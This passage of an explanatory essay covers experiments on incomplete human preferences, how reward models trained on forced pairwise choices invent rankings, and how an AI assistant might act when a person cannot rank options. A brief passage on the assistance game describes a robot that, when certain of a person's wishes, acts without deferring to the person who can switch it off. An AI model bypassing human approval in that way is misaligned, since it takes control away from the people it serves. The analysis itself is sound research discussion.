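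Uncertainty about the word of the day does little to explain these gaps. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants known odds, 37% reported a gap. They conclude that the gaps came mostly from tastes, particularly from people not knowing how much risk they wanted to take.

But people can also answer "I don't know" because they lack information. In a further test, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs from 200 people. Two of the gambles each paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb and a hidden sum if it was, and the hidden sums were different. When asked how they ranked these two gambles, 36% said they didn't know, though presumably nearly all of them would have chosen the one with the larger sum if they had seen the amounts. Some people in the main experiment may likewise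 have had a preference they hadn't worked out, as Russell says of his Go player.

Nielsen and Rigotti also found that, when made to choose, 95% of participants went against at least one preference they had stated when "I don't know" was available. Counting every such reversal as a sign of a gap raises the share of participants with gaps to 98%. But slips alone can make almost as many people reverse a preference. Someone who randomly changed their answer on one pair in twenty would reverse at least one of 45 stated preferences about 90% of the time.

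The pattern of reversals is better evidence of gaps in preferences than the total number. People reversed themselves most often on the pairs that other participants said they couldn't rank, with a correlation of about 0.8. Carelessness wouldn't produce that pattern, but near-ties might, since people find those hard to rank too.

### A small-improvement test with urns

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, had participants pick a winning colour, red or black, and then choose which of two urns to draw a ball from. Drawing the winning colour earned them €15. One urn held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other held a known mixture, which changed five balls at a time from all red to all black over 21 choices. In each choice, participants could instead tick "I am indifferent between the two urns" and let a random device pick the urn.

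An urn with five more winning balls is clearly better, so a person who can rank all the urns should be indifferent at most once. About half of the participants ticked the box more than once. In a second experiment, participants chose between a gamble with known odds and a sure payment, and hardly anyone ticked the box more than once. This suggests the unknown proportions caused the difficulty, but it fits poorly with the finding that people report gaps about as often when they know the odds.

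Some of these people may have liked leaving the choice to chance. In a follow-up in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) found that only about half of those who showed the pattern behaved as people with a preference gap would. About a third seemed to want to randomize, and the rest fitted both explanations. So gaps are the better explanation for roughly a quarter of all participants, and a possible one for about a third, including that quarter.

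The follow-up depended on whether people would pay a little for the random option. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) point out in *Difficult Decisions* that this test assumes people with complete preferences who keep randomizing would be willing to pay to do so. They designed their own experiment to need weaker assumptions.

### Which shape is larger?

The participants were 218 undergraduates in Toronto. In each of 12 rounds, they saw two shapes and could bet on which had the larger area. At the end, one of their answers determined whether they won C$30. For each bet, they stated what known chance of winning the C$30 in a lottery they would accept instead. They could answer with a range, and for any chance inside it, a coin toss would decide whether they got the bet or the lottery. They could also mix the two bets at any odds they liked.

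Hedging can't explain why someone would answer "45% to 55%" for both bets, though a person with complete preferences may well want to hedge when they don't know the odds.

1. A 54% lottery falls inside the range, so the person takes a coin toss between that lottery and the bet on the left shape. If they can rank all the options, they must like this toss at least as much as the lottery.
2. The same is true of a toss between the lottery and the bet on the right shape.
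3. Someone who likes to hedge, and who likes each of two gambles at least as much as a third, also likes a mixture of the two at least as much as the third. So they like an even mixture of the two tosses at least as much as the lottery.
4. Half the time, this mixture gives them the 54% lottery. The other half, it gives them one of the two bets at random, which wins 50% of the time whichever shape is larger. Their overall chance of winning is 52%.
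5. They therefore like a 52% chance of C$30 at least as much as a 54% chance, which nobody does.

The first step assumes completeness. Someone who can't rank the bet against the lottery may take the coin toss without liking it at least as much as the lottery, in which case there is no contradiction.

People's answers fitted ordinary expected utility theory in 53% of rounds, and 12% of participants fitted it in every round. In about 21% of rounds, the answers fitted no complete preferences of the kind just described, even allowing for hedging. Most participants (73%) gave such answers at least once, and 42% did so in three or more rounds. Confusion explains only part of this, because 62% of the people who passed three checks with obvious answers still gave such answers at least once.

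When people did give ranges, the ranges looked much as Bewley's theory predicts. Under the theory, someone who thinks the left shape has a 40% to 70% chance of being larger should give the right shape 30% to 60%. The four numbers then average 50%, however wide the ranges are. In about half of the rounds with a range, the average fell between 49% and 51%. Halevy and colleagues present this result cautiously because they didn't design the experiment to test the theory.

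One comparison varied the number of things people had to weigh. Participants saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas, and they picked the larger shape about equally often in both cases. But comparing squares requires only one length, while comparing rectangles requires two. Half of the participants said that each bet on the squares was worth exactly a 50% chance, as an indifferent person would, but only 18% said this for the rectangles. Answers that hedging could not explain rose from 19% for the squares to 28% for the rectangles.

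However, these gaps are in people's beliefs rather than their preferences. Everyone wanted the C$30, and they could have used a ruler to find out which bet to take. The experiment is good evidence that people can fail to rank *bets*, but Russell's claim is about someone who has already seen how everything turns out.

### Headphones and gift cards

Choices between goods avoid this problem, since the person gets whatever they choose. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither, although he would gladly have bought either if it had been the only one there. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues recreated his situation with five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths.

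They analysed the choices of 282 people at the University of St Andrews, who saw every possible menu of two to five headsets. One group had to choose each time. The other could postpone, but doing so would lose them 50p or £1 if that menu later determined their prize. One participant in four won a headset. Of those who could postpone, 35% did so at least once. The model described earlier, in which people postpone only because of gaps in their preferences, explained the behaviour of 81% of these postponers better than a complete ranking did. It fit perfectly for 30% of them.

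People who could postpone were also more likely to make perfectly consistent choices (71%, against 57% of those who had to choose). This doesn't by itself show that forced choices between incomparable headsets cause contradictions, because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After Costa-Gomes and colleagues adjusted for how consistent random choices from the same menus would be, the difference shrank from 14 percentage points to 4.

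Postponing is also an imperfect sign of a gap. In the first of two experiments, 58 people postponed at least once when the menu had only one headset, so they had nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people, but report that including them would have strengthened the main results. People in that experiment could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have paid to postpone in order to learn more. The second experiment did not let people try the headsets first, and they postponed about as often.

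The gaps may have been temporary. Among people who had to choose every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, although they learned nothing new about the headsets. They may have been forming their preferences as they went along. Russell allows for preferences that haven't formed yet, so a gap that closes after twenty minutes with product descriptions would not be a serious problem for his view.

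The gift-card experiment described earlier can also separate gaps from ties. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) analysed 273 people who each made 50 choices between pairs of £10 cards for shops, cafés and restaurants. Everyone received a pair of cards, and half of the participants could postpone for 30p. In the latest figures (Gerasimou, 2026), a complete ranking best explains the choices of 33% of participants and an incomplete one those of 22%, while the remaining 45% fit neither well. Most of those with an incomplete ranking had both ties and gaps. Gerasimou inferred these from which cards people selected and when they postponed, whereas other experiments have let people report the two separately.

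The 22% figure may be too high. A ranking could count as a good fit despite errors equivalent to five wrong choices out of 50, and six items have 4,683 possible complete rankings, including those with ties, but more than 200,000 incomplete ones. Some people who have a complete ranking but make a few mistakes will therefore happen to fit an incomplete ranking better.

### Many people, few choices

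| Experiment | Sign of a gap | People who showed it at least once | Share of all choices or rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Saying "I don't know" | 39% | 3% |
| Halevy and colleagues | Answers that hedging can't explain | 73% | 21% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Postponing | 35% | 17% |
| Gerasimou | Postponing | 51% | 7% |

One genuine gap is enough to show that a person's preferences are incomplete, so the first column of figures matters most for the completeness axiom. But those figures also depend on how many questions the experimenter asks, since people have more chances to show a gap or make a mistake when there are more questions. The second column matters more for predicting choices. Nielsen and Rigotti think that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well in decisions as simple as those in their experiment.

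Some experiments don't support even these modest figures. In one, people chose between four paid tasks, and a complete and transitive ranking could explain about 40% of their choices. Allowing for gaps, or for differences too small to notice, explained no more. But four tasks make only six pairs, which leaves few places for a gap to appear. In another experiment, random variation in people's choices explained most of why they mixed gambles, and gaps explained only a small part.

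The people who never showed a gap are also hard to interpret. Some probably had complete preferences over the options offered. Others may have used a rule of thumb to settle pairs they found hard to compare, such as taking the gamble with the higher minimum. So the share of people without signs of a gap is an upper limit on the share with complete preferences only if the signs are reliable, and none of them is entirely reliable.

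### From gift cards to whole futures

There is some reason to expect more gaps between futures than between gift cards. Participants reported gaps mainly between gambles that were far apart, and gave more puzzling answers when they had two lengths to compare instead of one. Futures can be much further apart than any two gambles, and they differ in far more ways.

But some of the gaps in these experiments would disappear in Russell's film test. The gaps about shapes came from not knowing which was larger. The gaps about gambles seem to have come from not knowing how much risk to take, and someone comparing two films of what actually happens isn't taking a risk. The choices involving headsets and gift cards are closest to his test, since people chose between things they could have for certain. But participants had far less reason to think hard about a prize worth £20 than someone choosing between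 two lives would have.

A few studies involve weightier choices. In 2021, Duncan McElfresh and colleagues asked people to choose between hypothetical patients waiting for a kidney, with the option to say they were undecided. A person may decline to choose because they think the patients have equal claims or because choosing seems unfair, so the researchers compared several models of indecision.

Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option a lower and an upper utility instead of a single number. They show how data on a population's choices can sometimes reveal that at least some people's preferences are incomplete, and they apply the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio, where voters made real choices about a shared future. This kind of test needs no laboratory, but it can't identify which voters have gaps in their preferences, and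 voters usually know much less about the candidates than a viewer of Russell's films would know about the two futures.

The economist Steven Levitt came closer to studying choices between lives in a paper published in 2021. People who were struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, tossed a virtual coin to help them decide. Those whose coin came up for a change were more likely to make one, and six months later they were happier on average than those whose coin came up for staying put. Their indecision looks more like ignorance of which option was better than a gap in their preferences. If neither option had been better for most of them, it would be surprising for change to make them happier on average. However, happiness is only part of what people want, and some of them could have had gaps in their preferences despite the average gain.

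None of these studies applied the small-improvement test to a major life choice, although this would be fairly easy to do. A researcher could ask people torn between two real job offers whether a slightly higher salary in one would make them prefer that offer. If it wouldn't, the researcher could ask again after they had visited both workplaces and talked to their potential colleagues. Russell should expect most of the gaps to close as people learn more, while his critics should expect many to remain.

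## What does an AI learn from comparisons between incomparable options?

Experimenters can let people answer "I don't know" or pay to put off a choice, but developers who train AI systems on human judgments usually show a person two options, such as two chatbot replies, and require them to pick one. The developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each option a single number. They then train the system to produce options with high numbers. Because each option gets a single number, the reward model ranks every pair, including pairs that nobody could rank. The ranking depends on the formula that connects the numbers to the picks.

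### Three comparisons and an invented ranking

The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(X) and r(Y) are the numbers for two options, the probability that a person picks X is

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(Y) − r(X))).

Equal numbers give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose someone always picks the slightly improved job abroad (A+) over the ordinary one (A), but cannot rank either job against a life near their family (B). When they have to choose between B and either job, they pick at random. They face each of the three comparisons equally often.

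| Comparison | Person's picks | Prediction of the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 100% | 82% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 68% |
| B over A | 50% | 68% |

The best fit is the set of numbers that makes the person's actual picks most probable. With those numbers, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A+ won three quarters of its comparisons, B half and A a quarter, so B's number is exactly in the middle, about 0.76 below A+ and 0.76 above A.

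The picks give no evidence that B is better than A or worse than A+. B comes second only because the person picked at random when it was an option, so it won half its comparisons. Collecting more picks in the same proportions doesn't change the best fit, but changing the proportions does. If the person compares A+ with A ten times as often as the other pairs, the distance between A+ and B grows from 0.76 to 1.67, and the model predicts that they will choose A+ over B 84% of the time. The extra picks only repeat a preference that was already clear and add no information about B.

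Someone else might really rank A+ above B and B above A, but choose a little erratically, with the percentages in the right-hand column. The best fit for this person has exactly the same numbers as the best fit for the first. The formula describes the second person's choices perfectly and the first person's badly. A developer could see this by going back to the raw choices, but not from the reward model alone.

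A system that followed the invented ranking would choose B over A and A+ over B, and neither choice goes against the person's preferences. The ranking does harm when the system gives something up to follow it. If the reward model also scores a saving of $1,000 at 0.5, and adds the parts of an outcome together, the system will spend $1,000 of the person's money to move them from A to B.

Some developers let people skip a pair and then discard it. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), this is the most common way to handle options people can't compare. In the example, only the choices of A+ over A remain. The data then has no comparison between B and either A or A+, but the reward model still gives B a number, which depends on how B resembles options the person did compare.

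A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, defends using a single reward model. It argues that helpfulness and harmfulness may have no common unit, but that it is still better for humanity if a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb than if it explains. It concludes that people should judge which reply is better overall, and that developers should not score the two qualities separately. This is good advice when people have an overall preference, as they do about the bomb, but it doesn't help with A and B, which the person can't compare overall.

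### Adding a "tie" button

Statisticians have extended the formula to allow a third answer, "about the same". In Pejaver Rao and Lawrence Kupper's 1967 version, people can't state a preference when the difference between the two numbers is below some threshold. In Roger Davidson's 1970 version, the probability of each answer is its weight divided by the total of the weights. If X's number exceeds Y's by δ, the weights are exp(δ/2) for X, exp(−δ/2) for Y and a constant ν for a tie. A large ν describes someone who reports ties readily.

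In both versions, a tie is most likely when the two numbers are equal and becomes less likely as they move apart. Fitting the model to a "tie" answer therefore moves the numbers closer together. This is correct for someone who is indifferent. But someone with a gap in their preferences will also answer "about the same" if the only alternative is to pick a side, and the model will treat the two options as close in value.

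Suppose the person answers "tie" when comparing B with either A or A+, but always prefers A+ to A. Davidson's model can match these answers almost perfectly. It places B halfway between A and A+, with ν set so that options half that distance apart usually tie, while A+ is usually preferred to A. The model thus misrepresents a gap in the person's preferences as a difference too small to notice, as in Luce's account.

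The mistake shows up with a further improvement, A++, which the person prefers to A+ but still can't rank against B. If they compare all four options equally often, the best-fitting model gives A+ and B the same number. It must then predict the same answers for A++ against A+ as for A++ against B. Since the person always prefers A++ to A+ but never prefers it to B, the model does best by predicting a preference half the time in both comparisons.

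A "can't compare" button alone wouldn't fix this, because a model that gives each option only one number can't represent the fact that A++ is far better than A but not better than B.

### Four answers and several numbers

Drago and colleagues give each option a number for each of several objectives, such as the speed and safety of a car journey. People can give four answers, which separate indifference from incomparability, as Eliaz and Ok do. Each answer gets a score that depends on how far the first option leads the second on each objective.

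| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first is better | Half the sum of the leads |
| The second is better | Minus half the sum of the leads |
| Indifferent | α |
| Incomparable | γ times the spread of the leads, plus β |

The *spread* is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each lead and the average lead. With two objectives, it is the difference between the two leads divided by √2. The constants α and β measure how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and γ measures their sensitivity to conflict between objectives. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answer, this is Davidson's model. If ties are also excluded, it is Bradley and Terry's model.

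The table shows what the model predicts for two objectives when α is 0.5, β is 0 and γ is 1.

| Leads of the first option | First better | Second better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 88% | 0% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 and −3 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| 3 and 0 | 30% | 2% | 11% | 57% |
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |

The first two rows are reasonable. The third is odd, because the first option is ahead on one objective and level on the other, so the person has no reason to hesitate. The spread measures how unequal the leads are, even when none is negative. Drago and colleagues prevent this result with two objectives by requiring γ to be below about 0.71. At γ = 0.5, a preference becomes the most likely answer in the third row (48%, against 31% for "incomparable"), while "incomparable" is still the most likely in the second, at 70%. With four or more objectives, no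 value of γ satisfies all their requirements.

The value of γ also determines how willing the person is to trade one objective for another. When β is 0 and γ is at its limit of 0.71, the person is more likely to answer "better" than "incomparable" only if the option is ahead on both objectives, which is the same as the both-standards rule. When γ is 0.5, a lead on one objective can make up for a deficit on the other if the lead is about six times as large as the deficit.

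The model passes the small-improvement test. In the original scores, A leads B by 10 on work and trails by 10 on family, while A+ leads B by 11 on work and trails by 9 on family. Even with γ at 0.5, the model predicts "incomparable" more than 99% of the time for A and B and for A+ and B, but its most likely prediction for A+ and A is that A+ is better.

The model still contains a total ranking, because its scores for "better" add the leads together, which makes a point of work worth the same as a point of family. If a developer keeps only the answers that express a preference, those answers follow Bradley and Terry's formula exactly, with the sum of an option's scores as its reward. The simulated person rarely expresses a preference between A+ and B, but when they do, they choose A+ 88% of the time. The model doesn't fit someone who has no exchange rate between work and family, like the person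 whose forced picks are random.

### Why four answers are harder to fit

A developer fits a model by searching for the numbers that give the smallest penalty. The less probable the model made an answer, the larger the penalty for that answer. If the penalty is convex, or shaped like a bowl, moving steadily downhill always leads to the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that the penalty can't be convex for any four-answer model with two or more objectives that meets some basic requirements. The model's most likely answer must be a preference when one option is far better on everything, indifference when the two are level on everything, and "incomparable" when each is far ahead on something.

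The table shows what goes wrong. Leads of 3 and −3 explain an "incomparable" answer very well, and so do leads of −3 and 3. Halfway between them are leads of 0 and 0, which explain it badly. The penalty therefore has two low points with a hump in between, and a bowl has no hump. (The full proof also has to rule out a flat line.)

A search that moves downhill may then stop at a low point that isn't the lowest. Drago and colleagues' guarantee for this case includes an error that depends on how often people answer "incomparable", and more data doesn't reduce that error. For two objectives, they have a method that finds the lowest point by solving a limited number of bowl-shaped problems. They leave the case of three or more objectives open.

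Even with a perfect fit, answers involving two objectives reveal only the sum of the leads, not which objective is which or how strongly the objectives conflict. Suppose γ is 1 and one option leads another by 3 on one objective and 0 on the other. All four answers have exactly the same probabilities as they would if γ were 0.5 and the leads were 4.5 and −1.5. The first option is at least as good on both objectives in the first case, but worse on one of them in the second. The developer cannot tell which case is true from any number of comparisons without already knowing γ.

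With three or more objectives, the answers don't even show which objectives are in conflict. If an option leads by 3 on work, trails by 3 on family and is level on health, the answers are the same as if it led by about 1.7 on both work and family and trailed by 3.5 on health, provided the leads for every other pair change in the corresponding way. Infinitely many other sets of leads would also produce the same answers.

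Drago and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares and a simulated expert who makes 5,000 comparisons between its routes. With two objectives, reaching a target square and reaching the top row, the fitted model recovered the reward for the target almost exactly. When they added a third, staying away from obstacles, the fitted model wrongly attributed part of the obstacle penalty to the other two. They generated the expert's answers from the same model they were fitting, and they have not tested the method on people. They also assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are and that every "incomparable" answer comes from a conflict between objectives, though they acknowledge that people may also give this answer when they lack information.

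### What forced answers cost

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study how a system could learn the rule a person wants for decisions such as who should get a donor kidney. In their model, a person has several priorities with different weights and keeps separate tallies of the evidence for each option. If the evidence is plentiful and nearly balanced, the person is in *conflict*, as when a runaway trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. If there is hardly any evidence either way, they are *indifferent*, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

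If work and family count equally, the evidence for A+ over B is 11 points and the evidence for B is 9. The difference of 2 is 10% of the total, so someone who needs a difference of at least 25% is in conflict. They would be in conflict over A and B too. (Indifference is broader here than in the exact sense. A+ beats A on everything, but the total evidence is only 2 points, so the model may count the person as indifferent between them.)

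To find out whether people hesitate in real comparisons, Flanigan and Si coded transcripts from an earlier interview study in which 20 people each made three choices between kidney patients. They looked for people saying the choice was hard, changing their minds mid-sentence, going back and forth, hedging at length or showing discomfort at having to choose. Eighteen of the 20 showed at least one of these signs, and eight did so in at least two of their three choices. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

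That remark sounds like conflict. The count of 18 is weaker evidence, because phrases such as "I guess" and "probably" could count as hedging, and people often use them when thinking aloud. Someone who lacked information or was still working out their preference would talk the same way.

The rest of the evidence comes from simulations. The system learns how much weight a simulated person gives to each of five features, assuming that the person follows Bradley and Terry's formula. The learned rule then chooses among five candidates who differ on those features. In the first set of simulations, the person follows the formula unless they are in conflict or indifferent, in which case they choose in some other way. Flanigan and Si measure how much worse the rule's choices are, judged by the person's own weights. The first column gives this loss as a share of the typical difference between the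 best and worst candidates, and the second gives it as a share of the largest possible difference.

| How an undecided person picks | Average loss | Worst loss in a single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The error in the weights was between 14% and 24% of the maximum, compared with almost none when people followed the formula throughout. The learned rule still did well on average, so it can still be useful for making decisions in ordinary cases, but its weights are a less reliable description of what the person values. For example, people who fell back on their most important priority appeared to care about it more than they did.

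### Letting people say they can't decide

In a second set of simulations, people could report indecision, and the system chose each question to be as informative as possible. At moderate thresholds, a system that allowed all four answers needed about 25 questions to bring its error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale that runs to 2. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.34 for a system that discarded undecided answers and 0.16 for one that used forced comparisons, even though the simulated people in the forced comparisons followed the formula perfectly. Forced comparisons did best only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most pairs.

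An undecided answer is useful because it narrows the range of weights a person could have. Suppose someone gives work a share w of the total weight and family the rest, and that option A is better for work and option B is better for family. If they report conflict between A and B, and conflict means that the evidence for the two options differs by less than 40% of the total, then w must be between 30% and 70%. If they have to pick and they pick A, w is probably above 50%, but people whose weights are nearly equal pick almost at random, so one choice is only weak evidence.

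A system that offered a single "can't decide" answer learned the weights about as fast as one that separated conflict from indifference. The single answer is also easier for developers to explain, since it adds one button instead of two. But the simpler system was given both thresholds in advance, so once it had learned the weights, it could calculate whether a person was conflicted or indifferent about any pair. Developers who don't know the thresholds would need another way to tell the two apart.

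The distinction between indifference and conflict may also matter beyond learning weights. Flanigan and Si suggest that indifference shows where there is room for agreement. If one person is indifferent between two rules and another strongly prefers one, the group can choose that one without the first person losing anything. If the first person is in conflict, they lose something they care about under either rule. Someone who is indifferent between two flats should take the one that is $10 cheaper, but in the career example, $10 shouldn't decide between working abroad and staying near family.

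Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press "can't decide" to avoid the effort of thinking, and that the gains in their simulations might be smaller if the system couldn't choose its questions. Their target is a weighted sum of the priorities, so the system chooses by a total ranking even when the person reports conflict. They say that the rule with the highest sum may not be the one the person most prefers. Reports of indecision help the system find the weights faster, but they don't change how it chooses when two options conflict.

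### Preferences about the whole

An undecided answer can also come from someone with a complete ranking, if the question covers only part of what they care about. Suppose a rule must give each of two identical gifts to either Ann or Ben. Someone who wants Ann and Ben to get one each has a clear ranking of the four possible rules. But if a developer asks only who should get the first gift, that person can't answer without knowing who will get the second. In Flanigan and Si's model, the person considers both possibilities, and the reasons for Ann and for Ben cancel out exactly.

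Now suppose that Ann is a relative, and that the person gives equality 95% of the weight and family 5%. The reasons from equality still cancel, so only the preference for family affects their answers, and they lean towards Ann for each gift. A system that learns from these answers will give Ann both gifts, which is close to the worst result by the person's own standards. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of this kind cannot reveal the weight on equality, however many the developer collects.

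Another reason for caution about gaps is that people compare fragments for reward models, such as a single reply or decision, while Russell's films show two entire futures. Someone who can't rank two fragments may be able to rank the futures that contain them.

### Can an optimizer recognize a gap?

The philosopher Kangyu Wang thinks the problem lies in how AI agents are designed, not just in which questions are asked. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimizers cannot identify hard choices, meaning choices that involve a preference gap.

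Optimizers handle several objectives in two main ways. One is to combine them into a single number, which assumes that preferences are complete. The other is to list the options that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other option is better on one objective without being worse on another. Wang points out that this list doesn't identify which options a person can't rank. It could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, if cake has any value, though nobody finds that choice hard. It could also include two baskets of fruit that a shopper likes exactly equally.

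The argument is convincing for these two methods. The dreary job in a strange city, for example, would be on the list beside B because it is slightly better for work. But the argument doesn't rule out every optimizer, and Wang sketches one that might do better. It uses a multi-utility representation, a set of reward functions that weigh the objectives slightly differently, and the agent would treat a choice as hard when those functions rank the options differently. So the limitation seems to come from using one reward function, or none, to compare the undominated options, rather than from optimization itself.

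The difficult part of this proposal is deciding which reward functions to include. Their differences have to reflect weightings that the person takes seriously, and a developer can learn those weightings only by asking the person for more than forced choices. Training several reward functions on the same forced comparisons wouldn't reveal them. With enough of the three comparisons in the first example, every function would put A+, B and A 0.76 apart, which is a ranking the person doesn't have. With too few, the functions would differ only for lack of data.

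Wang treats language models separately. When a chatbot says that choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona is hard and gives sensible reasons, Wang sees it as predicting text in the role of someone who is choosing. On this view, the chatbot has no interest of its own in seafood or architecture, so the argument about optimizers may not apply to it. Wang says the same of language models that act as agents, because they work the same way underneath. This seems less persuasive when an agent acts on its choice. If it books a flight to Lisbon, the person who gave it the task would want to know whether it could tell a gap from a tie, however it works inside.

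When a model's probabilities are evenly split between two options, the choice could be hard, but as Wang points out, the split could equally come from a tie or from uncertainty. Applying the small-improvement test to the model's splits could rule out a simple tie, but as with people, it could not rule out uncertainty.

### Can people label a gap?

Wang concedes that a language model could in principle learn from labelled examples which choices people find hard, but doubts that the labels would be any good. Labellers would have to tell a gap in preferences from indifference or uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work, and few people have heard of the distinction. Wang also thinks that leaving the job to a small group of experts would be undemocratic.

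The experiments suggest this worry is partly right. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants rarely answered "I don't know" about two identical gambles, so people can apparently recognize a tie without training, at least an obvious one. But many did answer "I don't know" when some of the payoffs were hidden, so that answer can also reflect a lack of information.

Developers may not need people to make the distinction. When a person can't choose between two chatbot replies, the developer could run the small-improvement test by correcting a small error in one of them and asking again. Anybody can answer questions like these. To rule out ignorance as well, the developer would have to supply the facts the person was missing, which is feasible for replies about a recipe but much less so for replies about whether to emigrate.

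## What should an AI assistant do when a person has no ranking?

Nora and Omar each have to choose between working abroad, staying near their family and a compromise. Nora has a ranking, but her AI assistant doesn't know it. Omar has no ranking, even though he knows everything Russell's films could show him. If the assistant asks Nora which option she prefers, it learns a preference she already had. If it asks Omar, he may name an option just to end the conversation, or he may form a new preference.

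An assistant that averages over possible utility functions treats the two people alike. Suppose it considers two functions, one that counts work double and one that counts family double, and gives the first a probability of 60%.

| Utility function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work counts double | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Family counts double | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Average at 60% and 40% | 16 | 14 | 12 |

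A has the highest average, so an assistant that can't ask will book A for both of them. It can also calculate that asking a question is worth 4 points, because once it knows the right function it can always choose an option worth 20. This makes sense for Nora, because there is a 40% chance that going abroad would be a mistake for her, and a question would reveal whether it is.

Omar takes both weightings seriously and neither is the correct one, so the 60% isn't the probability of anything. It may only reflect how many similar people put work first. If he answers B just because he has to say something, the assistant will become certain that family counts double for him and will treat even the improved job abroad (A+) as 7 points worse than B.

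Wang similarly distinguishes two ways of using a range of weights. Robust optimization, an established engineering method, assumes that one set of weights is correct and looks for choices that do well across the range. Wang proposes detecting hard choices with a group of reward functions in which no member is the correct one, and more information wouldn't change that.

Asking Omar can still help, but the question may shape his preference instead of uncovering an existing one. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, cites the behavioural scientists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who argue that people often construct their preferences while answering. For example, asking people to choose can give a different result from asking them to name a price. A badly worded question might mislead Nora's assistant, but later evidence could correct the mistake.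 Omar has no earlier preference to check his answer against, so the wording may influence what he ends up wanting.

### A million people with the same default

The assistant could follow the rule of maximality and pick any option to which the person prefers no other. This is quick, and it seems fine for small choices. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, though a coin seems out of place in the choice facing Sartre's student. Laitinen and Sahlgren end *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* by considering whether a robot could treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and pick one. The assistant would have to remember its earlier picks, or it might trade A+ for B and then B for A.

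The larger problem is that software tends to pick the same way every time. If a million people were in Omar's position, a coin toss would send about half of them abroad, while a fixed default of going abroad would send all of them without going against anyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about AI systems that push people towards particular careers, or even particular ways of organizing society, before those people have formed a preference.

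Self-driving cars already work somewhat like this. As Wang describes them, their planning software combines safety, comfort, progress and other aims into one number, using weights that engineers adjust in test scenarios. Nobody claims that these weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk, but every car with the same software and settings makes the same trade-offs.

### Acting only when every standard agrees

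A more cautious assistant would apply Bewley's inertia to Omar's standards, swapping A for A+ but never moving him between A and B. The danger is that it would too often do nothing. In the earlier calculation with ten independent criteria, a person who allowed limited trade-offs could rank 42% of pairs, so this assistant would not act on the other 58%. Inaction is also impossible in some situations, such as driving a car in traffic.

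Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study this kind of caution in the assistance game, a formal model of Russell's machine, here called a robot. The robot can make a proposed change at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who approves the change or switches the robot off. With a single utility function and a person who never makes mistakes, deferring is always at least as good as acting. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain what they want, the robot does better by not deferring.

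When people have to choose between options they can't rank, their choices look like mistakes. In the model, such a person has two utility functions and combines them with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. Suppose the weight Omar gives to work averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. He will pick A over B half the time and A+ over B about 69% of the time, but he will pick A+ over A every time.

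A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat Omar's changes of mind as errors. If it is certain that work and family count equally, it values A+ at 6 and B at 5. Letting Omar decide is worth about 5.7 on average, which is less than 6, so the robot sends him abroad without asking.

Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by giving the robot a separate payoff for each of the person's utility functions. One action *dominates* another if all its payoffs are higher. They prove that if the person makes no mistakes, no other action dominates deferring, whether or not the robot is uncertain.

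This protects Omar less than it seems to. Suppose he lives near his family and the robot proposes A. In the model, he keeps what he has unless the proposal is better, so deferring leaves him with 0 for work and 10 for family. Acting at once gives him 10 for work and 0 for family. Neither result dominates the other, so the payoffs don't rule out sending him abroad without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then remains undecided and takes no action. This additional rule protects Omar, and it amounts to Bewley's inertia.

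The robot also still needs to be uncertain about what the person wants. If it knows exactly and the person makes mistakes, some other action always dominates deferring, even when the person has several utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot that has to learn several functions to be more uncertain, and so to defer more often.

### Waiting and asking

The assistant could also keep both options open, perhaps by asking the employer for another month. For Nora, this is worth up to 4 points if she can use the time to work out her ranking. For Omar, it is worthwhile only if he is likely to make up his mind. Otherwise he accepts the drawbacks of waiting and faces the same choice a month later, unless the offer has lapsed and left him with only one option.

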